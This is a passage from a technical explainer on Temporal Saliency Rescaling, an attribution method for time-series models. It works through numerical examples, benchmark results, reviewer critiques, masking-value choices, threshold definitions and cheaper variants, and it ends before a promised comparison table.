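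The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose that 50 cells in one hour contribute 0.1 each, and that in another hour only one cell contributes, with a value of 0.6. The first hour has a time-relevance score of 5, so each of its cells gets $5\times0.1=0.5$. The single cell in the other hour gets $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, although it contributed six times as much as any of them. This is a concern for a user looking for one abnormal reading in an otherwise quiet hour.

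Whether the new ranking is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. For a linear model, the base map gives each cell's exact contribution, so a user who wants to know how far each number moved the prediction should keep the base map. A user who mainly wants to know where to look may not mind that TSR gives more weight to everything in the busiest hour. Ismail and colleagues don't derive the product, and the example gives no reason to prefer it to alternatives such as using the time-relevance score only to select time steps.

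In this example, the time-relevance score multiplies both cells in an hour by the same number, so it cannot change their order. If the base map ranks the features at 3 a.m. in the wrong order, only the feature masks can correct it. Because this model is linear, masking features reproduces the base scores. In a nonlinear network, masking one feature can change the scores of the others, so the feature-relevance scores may differ from the base map.

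### The loss of sign and completeness

TSR takes absolute values in both stages, so its scores are never negative. At hour 2, the blood pressure reading lowered the predicted risk by 0.5, but its TSR score is 1.25, positive like oxygen's 5.00, even though the two readings moved the risk in opposite directions. A doctor who sees only the TSR map cannot tell whether a reading is reassuring or alarming. The simplest remedy is to keep the base map next to the TSR map and read the direction from the base map, if the base method gives signed contributions.

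TSR scores also lose completeness. The six integrated-gradients scores add up to 2.3, the difference between the prediction and the prediction for a table of zeros. The TSR scores add up to 7.73, which for this linear model is the sum of the squared time-relevance scores ($0.04+6.25+1.44$) and has no meaning in terms of the output. Doubling every weight would double the prediction and the base scores but quadruple the TSR scores. So a cell that scores 4 for one patient and 1 for another may not have mattered four times as much for the first.

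Dividing a TSR map by its total makes the scores add up to 1, but that does not make them shares of the prediction. When inputs interact, the feature-relevance scores overcount even before TSR multiplies them by the time-relevance scores. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients gives each input $\tfrac12$. Masking either input makes the whole map zero, so each gets a feature-relevance score of 1, and the two scores sum to twice the output. Users who want to check completeness for integrated gradients therefore have to do so on the base map, before applying TSR.

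A method can score individual cells and still keep both properties. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) compute signed Shapley values for the cells of a forecasting model's input in *TempShap*. The scores sum exactly to a change in squared forecasting error, not to a change in the forecast itself. A positive score means the cell made the forecast more accurate. On redundant inputs, they found that one-at-a-time scores gave too little credit to readings that could substitute for one another, and that the signed scores ranked cells more reliably in deletion tests.

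### One cell or a whole row

The published algorithm is ambiguous about the second mask. In the paper, Ismail and colleagues describe the line as masking feature $i$ at time $t$, but the formula beside it is $\overline X_{i,:}=0$, which in their notation masks feature $i$ at all time steps. In their separate NeurIPS supplement, the formula in the same line is $\overline X_{i,t}=0$, which masks a single cell.

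The single-cell mask gives a feature a separate score at each time step, as in the table above, while the row mask gives it one score for the whole series. With the row mask, the final map is that score times the time-relevance score, so the ratio between any two features is the same at every time step that passes the threshold.

In the six-cell example, masking the entire oxygen row changes the map by $0.1+2.0+0.2=2.3$, and masking the blood pressure row changes it by 1.6. At hour 3, the row version gives oxygen $2.3\times1.2=2.76$ and blood pressure $1.6\times1.2=1.92$, so oxygen scores higher even though blood pressure contributed five times as much at that hour. A row mask can show which features matter and which hours matter, but it cannot find a feature that matters only in the morning. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about Shapley scores, which can locate a feature's influence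 in time only if the feature is masked at one time step rather than at all of them.

The authors very probably meant the single-cell mask. It fits their wording and their estimate of the computation required, which counts a separate map for every feature in every time step that passes. A row mask inside that loop would repeat the same $N$ calculations at each of those time steps and get the same answers. The supplement also has a version for groups of features that masks the group at one time step only, and a variant that needs less computation, Temporal Feature Saliency Rescaling, that masks whole rows by design. Someone reimplementing TSR from the paper alone could easily mask whole rows by mistake, which would give the same results as that variant but take as much computation as TSR. Users can check the mask in the authors' public code, *TS Interpretability Benchmark* by Ismail, Gunady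 and colleagues, which keeps TSR with the MNIST experiments.

### Results on the 2020 benchmark

The main published comparison applies TSR to the plain gradient of a TCN on two of the layouts with planted signals, the middle box and the moving box. The last column gives the area under the accuracy curve as the top-scored cells are removed. A lower value means accuracy falls faster.

| Layout | Method | AUPR | AUP | AUR | Accuracy area |
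|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box | Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 |
| Middle box | Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 |
| Middle box | SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 |
| Middle box | Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 |
| Moving box | Gradient | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| Moving box | Deep SHAP | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Moving box | SmoothGrad | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
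| Moving box | Gradient with TSR | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

TSR raised the gradient's AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box, gains of about 20% and 50%. It also came first on every other measure. But if these are the normal-sized boxes, shuffled scores would reach a precision of about 0.35, so TSR's precision of 0.381 on the middle box is only slightly better than shuffling, and its 0.326 on the moving box is no better.

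Ismail and colleagues also judged the maps by eye. TSR improved them across several networks and base methods, with exceptions among the noisier methods. The researchers also applied TSR to the digits they had fed to a TCN as 2 or 28 features, whose maps had been hard to read. Some of those maps then looked better than the ones from the image network or the single-feature version, though the researchers did not quantify the improvement. Since the failure appeared when a digit had more than one feature per time step, this is a fairly direct sign that TSR helps with the problem it was built for.

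A second set of figures comes from the authors' reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the source of the results for plain masking given earlier. It covers two layouts and three networks, of which the LSTM is the version with input-cell attention. The scores are AUPR:

| Layout and network | Gradient | Gradient with TSR | Masking | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box, LSTM | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.332 | 0.427 |
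| Middle box, TCN | 0.237 | 0.541 | 0.348 | 0.312 |
| Middle box, transformer | 0.288 | 0.437 | 0.382 | 0.295 |
| Rare time, LSTM | 0.218 | 0.378 | 0.180 | 0.025 |
| Rare time, TCN | 0.334 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.134 |
| Rare time, transformer | 0.027 | 0.307 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

TSR beat plain masking in all six rows, so comparing maps worked better than comparing outputs on these data. The margin was small for the transformer on the middle box (0.437 against 0.382). TSR also beat the gradient in five rows, and on the rare-time layout it raised the transformer's score from 0.027 to 0.307.

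The exception is the TCN on the rare-time layout, where TSR cut the gradient's AUPR from 0.334 to 0.103. This is surprising because most features in the layout's short window carry signal, so raising all the scores there should do little harm. The paper does not discuss the result. Because TSR can make a map worse, it is not a safe default.

The two sources also report different results for the middle box and a TCN. The paper reports 0.331 for the gradient and 0.399 with TSR, a gain of 0.068, while the reply reports 0.237 and 0.541, a gain of 0.304. Neither source explains the difference, though the runs may have used different background processes or box sizes. TSR helped on this layout in both sources, but neither gives error bars, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The figures also leave out the plain LSTM, whose maps can miss even the time steps TSR relies on.

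### "Expensive and also not novel"

The reviewers of Ismail and colleagues' paper liked the benchmark more than the remedy, TSR. One praised the study of existing methods but dismissed TSR as "expensive and also not novel". Another thought the whole paper was not novel enough, complained that it gave no guidance on the threshold, and kept the same score after the reply. A third still wanted TSR compared with attribution methods made for time series. The reviewer who had asked about plain masking thought the paper worth including, despite the others' view that its contribution was marginal.

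The criticism that TSR requires a lot of computation is plainly right, and the authors accepted it. Without a threshold, TSR needs 2,551 maps for one of the benchmark's series of 50 features and 50 time steps, where the gradient alone needs one. They argued that other researchers had accepted even more computation in a well-known test of relevance maps, which retrains the entire network after removing the top-scored inputs. That comparison is a little generous to TSR, because researchers retrain the network once per experiment to evaluate a method, while a hospital would have to run TSR again for every patient.

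The reviewer is partly right about novelty. Ablation and occlusion, both older than TSR, also hide part of an input and measure what changes. Scoring the change in a relevance map, and giving time and features separate scores, is a new combination, though a simple one. The authors called it an early attempt. Whether the combination works matters more to a user, and the NeurIPS meta-review was more pointed about this. It recorded a dispute over whether the two-step approach was useful for time series and whether the experiments showed it. The meta-reviewer asked the authors to convince readers of TSR's value, if appropriate through extensive ablations, which here means tests that remove one part of the procedure at a time.

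The published results compare the gradient with TSR to other methods without it, and do not test the two stages separately. A natural ablation would multiply the base map by the time-relevance score alone, leaving out the feature masks. If most of the gain remained, TSR would mainly be improving the choice of time steps, which ordinary maps already handled fairly well, and users could skip the computationally heavy second stage. If the gain disappeared, it would have depended on the feature masks, as Ismail and colleagues intended.

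### Later tests

An independent comparison on the same kind of data found less benefit from TSR. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, used the 2020 method to generate 60 datasets with one feature and 60 with several. They trained a convolutional network and a small LSTM on each dataset and kept the networks with accuracy above 90%. On these they ran the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion, each with and without TSR.

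Their first measure is the number of planted cells among the k top-scored cells, where k is the total number of planted cells. On this measure, the plain methods did slightly better than their TSR versions on both single-feature and multi-feature data. Their second measure is the share of a map's total relevance that lies on planted cells, and the results were mixed. On single-feature data, for instance, TSR raised the gradient's score and lowered Gradient SHAP's. The TSR maps concentrated their relevance on slightly fewer cells, which makes them easier to read.

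The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with the 2020 results. In the six-cell example, suppose the planted cells are the two strongest contributors, 2.0 and 1.0. Integrated gradients puts 77% of its absolute relevance on them and TSR puts 80%, so TSR does better on this measure. But integrated gradients ranks both planted cells in its top two, while TSR ranks only one of them there. Multiplication makes a map more peaked, which can raise a score-weighted measure like the 2020 measures even when the ranking gets worse.

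Some of the test conditions also put TSR at a disadvantage. Ismail and colleagues had already named two of the four base methods, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, as the exceptions in their supplement. With a single feature, masking the time step is the same as masking the feature, so TSR has no features to separate and its score is just the square of the time-relevance score. Höllig and colleagues also averaged over both networks, one of them a plain LSTM. Even so, their data include many multivariate sets of the kind TSR was designed for, and they found no method that dominated the plain gradient and occlusion.

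Islam and Fox tested TSR on real data, forecasting electricity use and road traffic from five features. They used integrated gradients as the base method and measured how much the forecast changed when they masked either the top-scored cells or all the others. Among eleven methods, adding TSR moved integrated gradients from sixth to fourth place on electricity and from fourth to third on traffic. The average rank improved only from 5.7 to 5.0 and from 3.8 to 3.0, and the TSR averages leave out the largest of the five forecasting models because the runs took too long. Plain feature ablation, which uses no relevance map, came second on both datasets. Islam and Fox's own method came first. They had an interest in that outcome, but no obvious reason to favour ablation over TSR.

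*EXCODER* (2026), which explains classifiers through learned codes for short stretches of a series, raises a different objection, that scoring individual time points, as TSR does, may hide dependencies within a stretch. If a network recognises a heartbeat by the shape of a wave, masking one time step at a time leaves most of the wave in place, and the network may still recognise it from the neighbouring readings. Comparing maps partly guards against this, as the redundant pair of inputs above showed, but only if the base method changes its scores when one of the redundant inputs is masked.

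## Choosing the base method and the masking value

TSR scores a reading by how much the relevance map changes when the user masks that reading. The base method must therefore produce a map that changes whenever masking changes the prediction and stays the same when the user masks nothing. Several of the methods that Ismail and colleagues tested can break one of these conditions. The masking value needs equal care because the network receives it in place of the original reading.

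### Why the plain gradient can fail

In a linear model the prediction is a weighted sum of the cells:

$$S_c(X)=b+\sum_{i,t}w_{i,t}\,x_{i,t},\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}}=w_{i,t}$$

As noted earlier, masking never changes this gradient, so TSR returns an empty map even if hiding one reading would halve the predicted risk.

Integrated gradients gives each cell of this model the score $w_{i,t}(x_{i,t}-\bar x_{i,t})$. Replacing the reading with a masking value $v$ changes that one score to $w_{i,t}(v-\bar x_{i,t})$ and leaves the rest alone, so

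$$\Delta^{\text{feature}}_{i,t}=|w_{i,t}|\,|x_{i,t}-v|$$

This is exactly how far the mask moves the prediction. In practice, people use linear models for forecasting, including DLinear, one of the five models Islam and Fox tested.

Gradient maps can also give misleading scores when the model is nonlinear. Suppose the model converts the weighted sum into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. The gradient for a cell is then $p(1-p)\,w_{i,t}$, and a mask can change only the factor $p(1-p)$, which all cells share. That factor is 0.197 at a risk of either 73% or 27%. A mask that cuts the risk from 73% to 27% therefore leaves the gradient map unchanged and gets a score of zero, while a weaker mask that cuts the risk to 50% raises the factor to 0.25 and gets a positive score. Explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability doesn't help, because the weighted sum is linear and no mask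 changes its gradient.

In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until masking switches a unit on or off. Masking a whole time step in a deep network usually switches many units, which is probably why the gradient worked as a base method in most of the 2020 tests.

Completeness rules this failure out. If the scores always add up to the output minus the output for a fixed reference, the reference term cancels when TSR subtracts one map from the other. With $X'$ for the masked series,

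$$\sum_{j,s}\big(R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X')\big)=S_c(X)-S_c(X')$$

TSR adds up the absolute values of these differences, and their total cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the plain sum:

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\big|S_c(X)-S_c(X')\big|$$

Integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling with a fixed reference both guarantee, up to numerical error, that a mask that changes the prediction changes the attribution map by at least as much. DeepLIFT guarantees this only for networks that do not multiply activations, which excludes LSTMs and transformers. The guarantee sets only a minimum change, and a map can still change for bad reasons.

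### Noise that looks like relevance

SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP are the two base methods whose maps did not clearly improve under TSR in the 2020 study. Ismail and colleagues tentatively suggested that SmoothGrad's maps did not improve because it adds noise, and a noisy gradient may not be a suitable base.

Suppose each score from a random method is a stable value plus an error that differs between runs. Two runs on the same unmasked series then differ by

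$$\sum_{i,t}\big|e_{i,t}-e'_{i,t}\big|$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the errors in the two runs. The absolute values prevent the errors from cancelling, so the total grows with the number of cells. If the errors are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, each cell adds about $1.13\,s$.

In this example, Gradient SHAP explains a linear model with every weight equal to 1. The input is a hospital record of 192 standardised cells, and each map uses 25 random references from the training data. The example leaves out the noise that the method also adds to the input. A cell's score is its reading minus the average of 25 reference values, so it varies between runs with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. Two maps of the same record therefore differ by about 43 in total, even with nothing masked. Masking a reading of 2 with zero should change the map by 2. With fresh references, that reading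 gets a feature-relevance score of about 45, but a reading whose mask has no effect gets about 43, so the final map is almost flat.

Using the same random seed for both maps solves this. Both maps then use the same 25 references, which cancel in the subtraction, and the reading gets a score of exactly 2. The user has to reset the seed before every map, because setting it only once at the start gives each map different draws. Taking more draws is a poor substitute, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of references. Reducing the false difference from 43 to 4.3 would take 2,500 references per map.

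Fixing the seed removes false differences, but the TSR map still depends on one set of draws. In a nonlinear network, another seed may give a different map, so comparing or averaging maps from a few seeds is worthwhile. On a linear model, TSR with SmoothGrad again returns zeros whatever the seed, because the gradient is constant regardless of the added noise.

It is unclear whether noise explains the 2020 results, because Ismail and colleagues report no test with fixed noise. Shapley value sampling also adds cells in a random order, yet their supplement does not list it as an exception. Its noise may have been smaller. In a linear model, every order gives a cell the same score, so the order matters only where cells interact.

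Users can check for the problem by running the base method twice on the unaltered series and adding up the absolute differences between the two results. The total should be zero, or tiny compared with the time-relevance scores. The same check catches a network left in training mode, where dropout switches off random units and makes even the plain gradient vary.

### Base methods that already mask cells

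Ablation, occlusion and Shapley value sampling run the model many times to make one map. TSR computes many maps, so the total number of runs is the number of maps times the runs per map. For a record of four features over 48 hours, one ablation map takes 193 runs, one for the original record and one for each of its 192 cells. TSR without a threshold computes 241 such maps, which takes 46,513 runs for a single patient. For a series of 50 features and 50 time steps, the total is about 6.4 million runs. On the same series, Shapley value sampling with 25 random orders would take about 160 million runs, and integrated gradients with 50 points on its path would take 127,550 gradient computations.

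The extra runs do provide some information. When TSR masks cell $a$ and ablation then measures cell $b$, the change in $b$'s score is

$$\big[S_c(X)-S_c(X_b)\big]-\big[S_c(X_a)-S_c(X_{ab})\big]$$

where the subscripts show which cells are hidden. This is zero if the two cells have separate effects that add up, and nonzero if they interact. In the earlier example of an output that levels off once $x_1+x_2$ reaches 1, ablation gives both inputs a score of zero at $(1,1)$. Once $x_1$ is hidden, hiding $x_2$ as well lowers the output by 1, so TSR on ablation gives $x_1$ a score of 1. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros leads to the same result with far less computation. Ablation makes sense as a base method mainly for short series, or for models that offer no gradients.

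### What to put in place of a hidden reading

For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each cell a feature-relevance score equal to its weight times the distance between the reading and the masking value. Suppose a patient's heart rate over four hours is 82, 84, 130 and 126 beats per minute, and the average in the training data is 85 with a standard deviation of 15. The table shows how the masking value affects the distance, in beats per minute, for three of the hours.

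| Masking value | Hour 1 (82) | Hour 3 (130) | Hour 4 (126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in raw units | 82 | 130 | 126 |
| Training average (zero in standardised units) | 3 | 45 | 41 |
| This patient's first heart rate | 0 | 48 | 44 |
| Random normal values, on average | 12 | 45 | 41 |
| Another patient, steady at 120 | 38 | 10 | 6 |
| The previous reading | none available | 46 | 4 |

Zero means different things in the first two rows. Standardising a feature subtracts its training average and divides by its standard deviation, so a standardised zero is an average reading. Masking heart rate with that value measures how the prediction would change if the heart rate were average. In raw units, a heart rate of zero is cardiac arrest. No living patient in the training data had that value, so the network may react strongly to it, which would make every ordinary reading look important.

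A raw zero can also be a real and informative value. Zero urine output is a sign of kidney failure, and a zero drug dose means the patient did not get the drug. Some datasets use zero for a missing test. In those datasets, masking a result with zero marks the test as never ordered, and doctors' reasons for not ordering it may be related to the risk.

Standardising does not make every average realistic. The MIMIC-III data that Islam and Fox used include the patient's gender, whose average falls between the two categories. In their electricity and traffic data, four of the five features are the month, the day, the hour and the day of the week. Replacing the hour at one time step with an average produces a sequence such as 2, 3, 11.5, 5. A forecasting model that reacts to this change may be reacting to the unrealistic sequence rather than to the loss of information about the time.

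Random normal values, which Islam and Fox chose for their own method after normalising the inputs, have the right overall spread. They also give an average reading a positive score (12 beats in the first hour of the example) because the replacement usually lies some distance from it, but a single draw can give a very different score. The draws add noise to TSR even if the base method has none, so the user should average several draws or at least fix them.

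Values from other patients are real readings, but they may not fit the readings around them. Islam and Fox's hospital data contain systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure as separate features. Swapping in another patient's systolic value can put it below the diastolic one, which is impossible. In the row for the steady patient at 120, a sick donor also makes the patient's fast heart rate look unimportant. Averaging over many donors reduces that effect. *Attribution Methods*, the documentation for Enguehard's tint library, describes a form of occlusion that samples replacements from the data instead of using zero.

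Masking a feature with its own past values gives replacements that suit the patient. The drawback is that, as the last row shows, a fast heart rate gets most of its score in the hour it begins and almost none an hour later, when the previous reading is already fast. This helps a doctor who wants to know when something changed, but misleads one who wants to know which readings support the prediction now. Drawing from the whole past instead of the last reading reduces this effect. According to Islam and Fox, WinIT generates its masking values from past features. FIT, another method for time series, trains a separate model to generate replacements, and some mask-learning methods learn the replacement values.

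Libraries differ in how much choice of masking value they offer. In tslens, a toolkit released in August 2026 that includes Islam and Fox's method, the user sets the masking values. The default is zeros, with random normal values as an option, so the default settings do not reproduce the original paper's masking. In DIANNA, another explanation library, *Source code for rise_timeseries* accepts either the mean or a user-written function, which allows a different rule for each feature.

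### The masking value in the original TSR

Published accounts disagree about which masking value TSR uses. The algorithm masks with zero in both the paper by Ismail and colleagues and its supplement. Islam and Fox write that TSR masks with "the first feature value", which suggests that the code differs from the published algorithm.

The phrase could mean the first number in the whole table or the first value of each feature. On the handwritten digits, the first number is a corner pixel, which is nearly always black background. That would be a sensible value for hiding part of a digit, particularly after standardisation, when zero is a shade of grey. It would be a poor choice for a hospital record, because if the first number were a heart rate of 82, the code would also write 82 into the temperature column. If each feature is instead masked with its own first value, as in the table above,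 masking the first hour changes nothing, so that hour always gets a time-relevance score of zero.

Users of the public code should find the line that sets the masking value before they interpret a map. A quick test is to change the first reading and see whether the masked values elsewhere change too.

Zero is a better masking value for the 2020 synthetic data than for most real data. Several of the synthetic backgrounds are centred on zero, so masking a planted cell with zero usually puts it halfway between the two classes. The benchmark's accuracy test fills hidden cells with realistic samples, but TSR's own masks do not, so good results on the synthetic series are weak evidence of how a zero mask behaves on raw clinical readings.

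### Matching the masking value to the reference input

Integrated gradients requires a second "uninformative" value, the reference input, in addition to the masking value. In the linear model, only the masking value of the two affects the TSR scores, because the reference $\bar x_{i,t}$ cancels when one map is subtracted from the other. A user who chooses the reference carefully but leaves the masking value at zero therefore gets a TSR map that measures readings against zero.

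In nonlinear models, both the reference and the masking value matter. For the output that levels off at $x_1+x_2=1$, with an input of $(1,1)$ and a mask of zero, a reference of $(0,0)$ gives each input a feature-relevance score of 1. With a reference of $(2,2)$, the whole path lies in the flat region before and after masking, so both maps are zero and each input scores 0. The second reference hides the redundancy that TSR could otherwise detect.

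Using the same value for masking and for the integrated gradients reference is a reasonable default. A masked cell then gets a score of exactly zero because it equals the reference, and "absent" means the same thing in both stages. If the two values differ, the masked cell still gets a score from the difference between them.

Masking a reading that already equals the masking value leaves the series unchanged, so TSR gives that reading a score of zero. With the default masking value, this happens to exactly average readings in standardised data. If a network lowers its risk estimate because a patient's potassium is normal, neither the base map nor the TSR map will attribute any of that change to the potassium reading. Repeating the analysis with a second masking value, such as one near the edge of the normal range, would reveal the omission.

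Zero can also be a bad reference for methods that don't mask anything. Jang and colleagues object that the straight path from zero to the input passes through unrealistic series, and propose random references that take time into account.

### TSInterpret and a study of lung ventilation

*TSInterpret* (Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma, 2023) describes a Python package for explaining time-series classifiers that includes TSR. The package takes its base methods from two libraries, Captum for PyTorch models and tf-explain for TensorFlow models. *TSR*, the documentation from FZI, the German research centre that develops the package, lists six base methods for TensorFlow and nine for PyTorch: the gradient, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, SmoothGrad, Shapley value sampling, ablation and occlusion.

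The user also states whether time or features come first in the input table, whether to normalise the scores, and whether to apply TSR. Turning TSR off gives the plain map for easy comparison. The axis order is worth checking, because the wrong setting would make the package treat features as time steps.

By default, TSR is on and the base method is the plain gradient, a combination that returns zeros for a linear model. SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP are available with TSR, although they were the exceptions in 2020. The documentation lists no argument for the masking value, so a user who wants a different value may have to edit the code. If the built-in value is zero, standardising the data before training is simpler than editing the code.

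In *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the package to study lung ventilation in 45 patients with lung cancer. The patients' scans show the lungs at 5 or 10 phases of a breath. For each small region of lung, the researchers computed 56 measures of brightness and texture at every phase and kept 38 after removing near-duplicates. An LSTM read these sequences and predicted whether the region was poorly ventilated. Its predictions overlapped well with separate ventilation scans, averaging a Dice score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect overlap.

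They layered TSR on integrated gradients, with zero as both the reference input and the masking value. Integrated gradients does not have the linear-gradient problem and involves no random draws. Their second stage hides a feature in all phases at once, so the procedure is the variant called Temporal Feature Saliency Rescaling. With 10 phases, it takes 49 maps instead of the 391 that full TSR would need without a threshold. As with any row mask, the map cannot show that a feature matters only while the patient breathes out.

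The breathing-out phases scored higher than the breathing-in phases, and three features stood out: the 10th and 90th percentiles of brightness and one measure of texture. Zhang and colleagues found that the sequences for these features differed between healthy and poorly ventilated regions. They explain that damaged tissue is denser and becomes even denser as air leaves. This makes the choice of features plausible, though a feature can differ between the groups without the network relying on it.

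The result about breathing out is less certain. The sequence starts at full exhalation, so breathing out fills its second half, and maps from LSTMs tend to favour recent inputs. This bias is smaller over 10 steps than over 100, but it could still affect the map. Zhang and colleagues also trained a transformer and a bidirectional LSTM that predicted about as well, and computing the same map for those networks would be a good test of the result.

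They call their masking value of zero a "non-informative reference point", which is reasonable if they standardised the features. In the raw units of a CT scan, however, zero is the density of water, and healthy lung is mostly air. Masking raw brightness with zero would replace healthy tissue with something that resembles fluid-filled lung, and the brightness features might score highly partly for that reason.

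## Setting the threshold, combining the scores and counting the cost

TSR scores features only in the time steps that pass the threshold α, so a high α saves computation but removes cells from the map. Ismail and colleagues advise choosing "a proper value" for α without naming one. They also use the symbol in two ways.

### Two meanings of alpha

In the published algorithm, α is a cut-off on the raw time-relevance score. That score is a sum of changes in the relevance map, so its size depends on the units of the output, the base method and the number of cells. Rescaling the model's output can therefore change which hours pass the same α, even though the model still ranks patients in the same order. In the earlier six-cell example, the three hours score 0.2, 2.5 and 1.2, so hours 2 and 3 pass when α = 0.55. Multiplying the output by ten gives scores of 2, 25 and 12, and all three hours pass.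 Dividing it by ten gives 0.02, 0.25 and 0.12, so no hour passes and the whole map is zero.

In the cost formula, α is instead the share of time steps that TSR skips. The supplement by Ismail and colleagues estimates that TSR needs about

$$T+T(1-\alpha)N$$

relevance maps, where $T$ is the number of time steps and $N$ the number of features. The first term covers masking each time step once. The second covers masking each feature in the share $1-\alpha$ of time steps that pass. The supplement also advises that α can be close to 1 in anomaly detection, which makes sense only if α is a share. An α of 0.95 then means that TSR examines the top 5% of time steps. As a cut-off on raw scores, 0.95 would let two of the three hours in the example pass.

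### The threshold as a quantile

Islam's library tslens resolves the ambiguity by treating the threshold as a share. It sets the cutoff at that quantile of the time-relevance scores, so 0.5 is their median and 0.0 keeps every time step. Multiplying the output by ten scales the scores and the cutoff equally, so the same time steps pass. The user also knows in advance roughly how many will pass.

In the six-cell example, the median threshold is 1.2. TSR requires a score above the threshold, so only hour 2 passes. The score for blood pressure at hour 3 drops from 1.20 to zero, although its contribution of 1.0 was the second largest in the table. Blood pressure at hour 2 contributed half as much but keeps its TSR score of 1.25.

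Hour 3 lies exactly on the median, and implementations can treat such ties differently. The tslens documentation describes skipping time steps below the quantile, so hour 3 would pass. In a long record, the treatment of ties usually affects one time step at most, but it matters more when many scores are equal. Suppose a patient stayed for 18 hours and the other 30 columns of a 48-hour table are padding that already equals the masking value. Those 30 hours have a time-relevance score of zero, so the median is zero too. If ties are kept, all 48 hours pass, while a strict rule keeps at most the 18 real ones.

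A quantile threshold also keeps the same number of time steps for every patient, regardless of how relevance is distributed over time. The prediction may depend on a single crisis for one patient and on a slow decline over two days for another. A median threshold keeps 24 of 48 hours for both, which is far too many for the first patient and possibly too few for the second. One alternative is to keep the highest-scoring time steps until they account for, say, 90% of the total time relevance. In the example, hour 2 accounts for 64% of the total and hours 2 and 3 together for 95%, so this rule would keep both. However, the user would no longer know the computing time beforehand.

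In later work, Islam and Fox ran TSR with integrated gradients and α = 0.55, which they describe as the best combination from the 2020 study. However, that study's published TSR table uses the plain gradient, and an α of 0.55 appears in neither the paper nor its supplement. The value may come from the public code. As a quantile, 0.55 keeps 22 of 48 hours if no scores are equal. In the six-cell example, it keeps only hour 2 as a quantile, but hours 2 and 3 as a raw cut-off. A study that reports a value of α should therefore also report the rule for applying it.

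### Normalising the scores

Several implementations normalise the scores. Islam and Fox's own method, WinTSR, compares predictions instead of maps, and normalises the time-relevance scores to stabilise the scaling before multiplying. The TSR class in TSInterpret normalises by default, and FZI's documentation lists no threshold argument for it. The effect of normalising depends on the formula.

The mildest version divides each time-relevance score by the largest one, so the scores 0.2, 2.5 and 1.2 become 0.08, 1 and 0.48. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of cells in the final map. Doubling a linear model's output then doubles the TSR scores instead of quadrupling them. A cut-off of 0.55 now keeps the time steps whose scores are more than 55% of the largest score.

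Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score, then divides by the range. The scores for the three hours become 0, 1 and 0.43. The least relevant hour gets zero even without a threshold, and the ranking of cells can change because the ratio of hour 3's score to hour 2's has fallen from 0.48 to 0.43. The distortion is worst when all time steps matter about equally. Scores of 2.3, 2.5 and 2.4 become 0, 1 and 0.5, so the first hour disappears from the map and the second gets twice the weight of the third, though the original scores differed by less than 10%.

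Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is common for model inputs, is a mistake here. The three hours would get scores of about −1.17, 1.27 and −0.11. Multiplying the feature scores by a negative number reverses their order, so at hour 3 the oxygen reading (0.2) would outrank the blood pressure reading (1.0).

These formulas all rescale the time-relevance scores. The user can instead divide each feature-relevance score by the total for its time step, so that multiplying by the time-relevance score spreads that hour's relevance over its features. At hour 2, oxygen gets $2.5\times 2.0/2.5=2.0$ and blood pressure gets 0.5. At hour 3, blood pressure gets 1.0 and regains second place. For a linear model explained with integrated gradients, this version returns the absolute size of every contribution and removes the extra weight that TSR gives to everything in a busy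 hour. It would then take extra computing time and add nothing to the base map, but the two can differ in a nonlinear network. The 2020 algorithms multiply the raw scores, and Ismail and colleagues report no comparison between ways of combining them.

Anyone reproducing published results has to match the normalisation. In tslens, the "legacy_normalize" setting restores the exact normalisation used for the published WinTSR numbers, so the default is different. Two tslens maps may not be comparable unless both used the same setting.

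### Scoring features in groups

The supplement by Ismail and colleagues offers two cheaper variants. The version with feature grouping leaves the time-relevance stage alone. Within each time step that passes, it masks $G$ neighbouring features together, measures the change in the map, and gives the resulting score to every feature in the group. The cost falls to about

$$T+T(1-\alpha)\frac{N}{G}$$

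maps. The user loses the ability to tell the members of a group apart. In the six-cell example, a group of two contains both features, so masking the group is the same as masking the whole hour. Oxygen and blood pressure then get identical scores: 0.04 at hour 1, 6.25 at hour 2 and 1.44 at hour 3.

The algorithm groups features by their order in the table, so the order matters. The hospital data of Islam and Fox have 32 features: four fixed facts such as age, 20 laboratory results and eight vital signs. In their listed order, groups of four would put heart rate with diastolic, systolic and mean blood pressure, which is reasonable. But the laboratory results are in roughly alphabetical order, and groups of four would separate haematocrit from haemoglobin, two closely related measures of red blood cells, and creatinine from blood urea nitrogen, which both reflect kidney function. Sorting the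 columns by organ system before training fixes this without extra computation.

Well-chosen groups also help with redundant readings. Masking systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure together shows how much the network relies on blood pressure, while masking only one of them may barely change the output. A doctor may also find the group score more useful.

Group scores depend on group size. A group of eight features will usually change the map more than a group of two because it hides more. Equal groups reduce the problem, but 30 features split into groups of four leave a last group of two.

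### Separate scores for time and features

The cheapest variant, Temporal Feature Saliency Rescaling (TFSR), uses the row mask described earlier. It multiplies one score per feature by one score per time step:

$$R^{\text{TFSR}}_{i,t}=\Delta^{\text{feature}}_i\times\Delta^{\text{time}}_t$$

There is no threshold, and the cost is $T+N$ maps. The table applies all the versions to the six-cell example.

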